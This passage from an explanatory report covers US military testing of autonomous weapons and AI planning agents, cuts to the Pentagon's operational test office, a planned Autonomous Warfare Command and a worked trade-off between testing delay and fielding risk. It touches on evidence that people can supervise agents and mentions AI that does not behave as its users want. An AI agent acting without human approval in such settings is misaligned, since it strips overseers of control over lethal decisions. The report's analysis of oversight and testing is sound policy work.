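Richard and colleagues think the main weakness is in the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. The test results may be accurate and the claim may be clear, but the reason for thinking the results support the claim no longer holds. They think narrower claims could be supported again if test methods mature. For example, testers might not be able to show that a planning agent gives good advice, but they might be able to show that, for supply convoys in one region, it never sends a message without a person's approval and its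 plans vary little between repeated runs. They want any approval of the system to state the conditions under which it expires and to name who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

The study's researchers did not test any agents. They based their conclusions on comparing methods with the known properties of agents. They also did not assess how to obtain evidence that people can supervise such systems. For Agent Network, that evidence may matter more than anything else, because the department's main assurance is that a human will make every targeting decision.

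### Fewer testers and more weapons

Under Directive 3000.09, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation sets standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major programmes and directs which changes need retesting. On 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive) and end its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found functions that were redundant and not required by law. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes adequately.

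Cutting this office by about half reduces the number of people outside the services who can read a test plan and notice, for instance, that all the trials took place in good weather. It does not halve the amount of testing, because the services run most operational tests themselves.

The number of weapons to test may grow quickly. For the 2027 budget, the administration requested $55 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which develops unmanned vehicles and autonomous weapons. The group's budget the year before was $225 million. Even if only a tenth of the request were granted, its budget would be about 24 times as large.

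In September 2026 Hegseth also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the organisation preparing it will try out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority to conduct operational tests. Testers inside the command would know the weapons and their users well, but they would report to a commander whose success depends on fielding those weapons, so an outside office with enough staff would become more valuable. The command may not be created as planned. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives a target of October 2027 for its first operations, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA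 Support Looks Tenuous* describes doubtful support in Congress.

### The dispute over speed

In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth called approval cycles of months and years unacceptable. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", by which he meant AI that does not behave quite as its users want. The military's joint targeting doctrine, revised in April, states that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

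On 28 September, Hegseth signed a memorandum that sets procedures to speed up the use of defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main instructions. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the information they need. If tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

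Much of this is sensible, because if the Navy has shown that a gun's ammunition is safe to store, the Army gains little by showing it again. Evidence about targets is harder to share. If a gun never fired at a friendly aircraft during trials at a remote desert base, that may be because very few flew near it, and the same gun could be dangerous beside a busy airfield. It would then matter a great deal whether the two bases count as the same "use".

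People who want more caution do not all oppose autonomous weapons. Ernst complained that policy had fallen behind the weapons. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads US Special Operations Command, can imagine AI choosing targets, but he said people must be confident that it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Human Rights Watch goes further and considers the 2023 directive inadequate for the ethical, legal and security risks, even when everyone follows it.

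Both sides are talking about lives, so a commander could in principle compare the expected deaths. Suppose drones attack a base once a month and kill two soldiers each time on average, and a new automatic gun would reduce that average to 0.5. If the gun were tested for three more months before use, about 4.5 more soldiers would die in that time. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the gun has a fault that would make it shoot down a friendly aircraft, and that the extra tests would find it. The commander should use the gun now if the aircraft would be a helicopter with 12 people aboard, because the tests would save only 1.2 lives on average, but she should wait if it would be an airliner with 150 people aboard, because they would save 15.

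The commander can estimate the harm from delay using recent attacks, but she depends on testers for the 10% figure, and with fewer testers it will be closer to a guess. She may also be able to avoid the choice. An interim approval could allow the gun to fire only when no airliner is within 20 kilometres. If airliners come that close for two hours a day, and attacks are equally likely at any hour, the base would keep about 92% of the protection. The testers could then use the three months to find out whether the gun has the fault.
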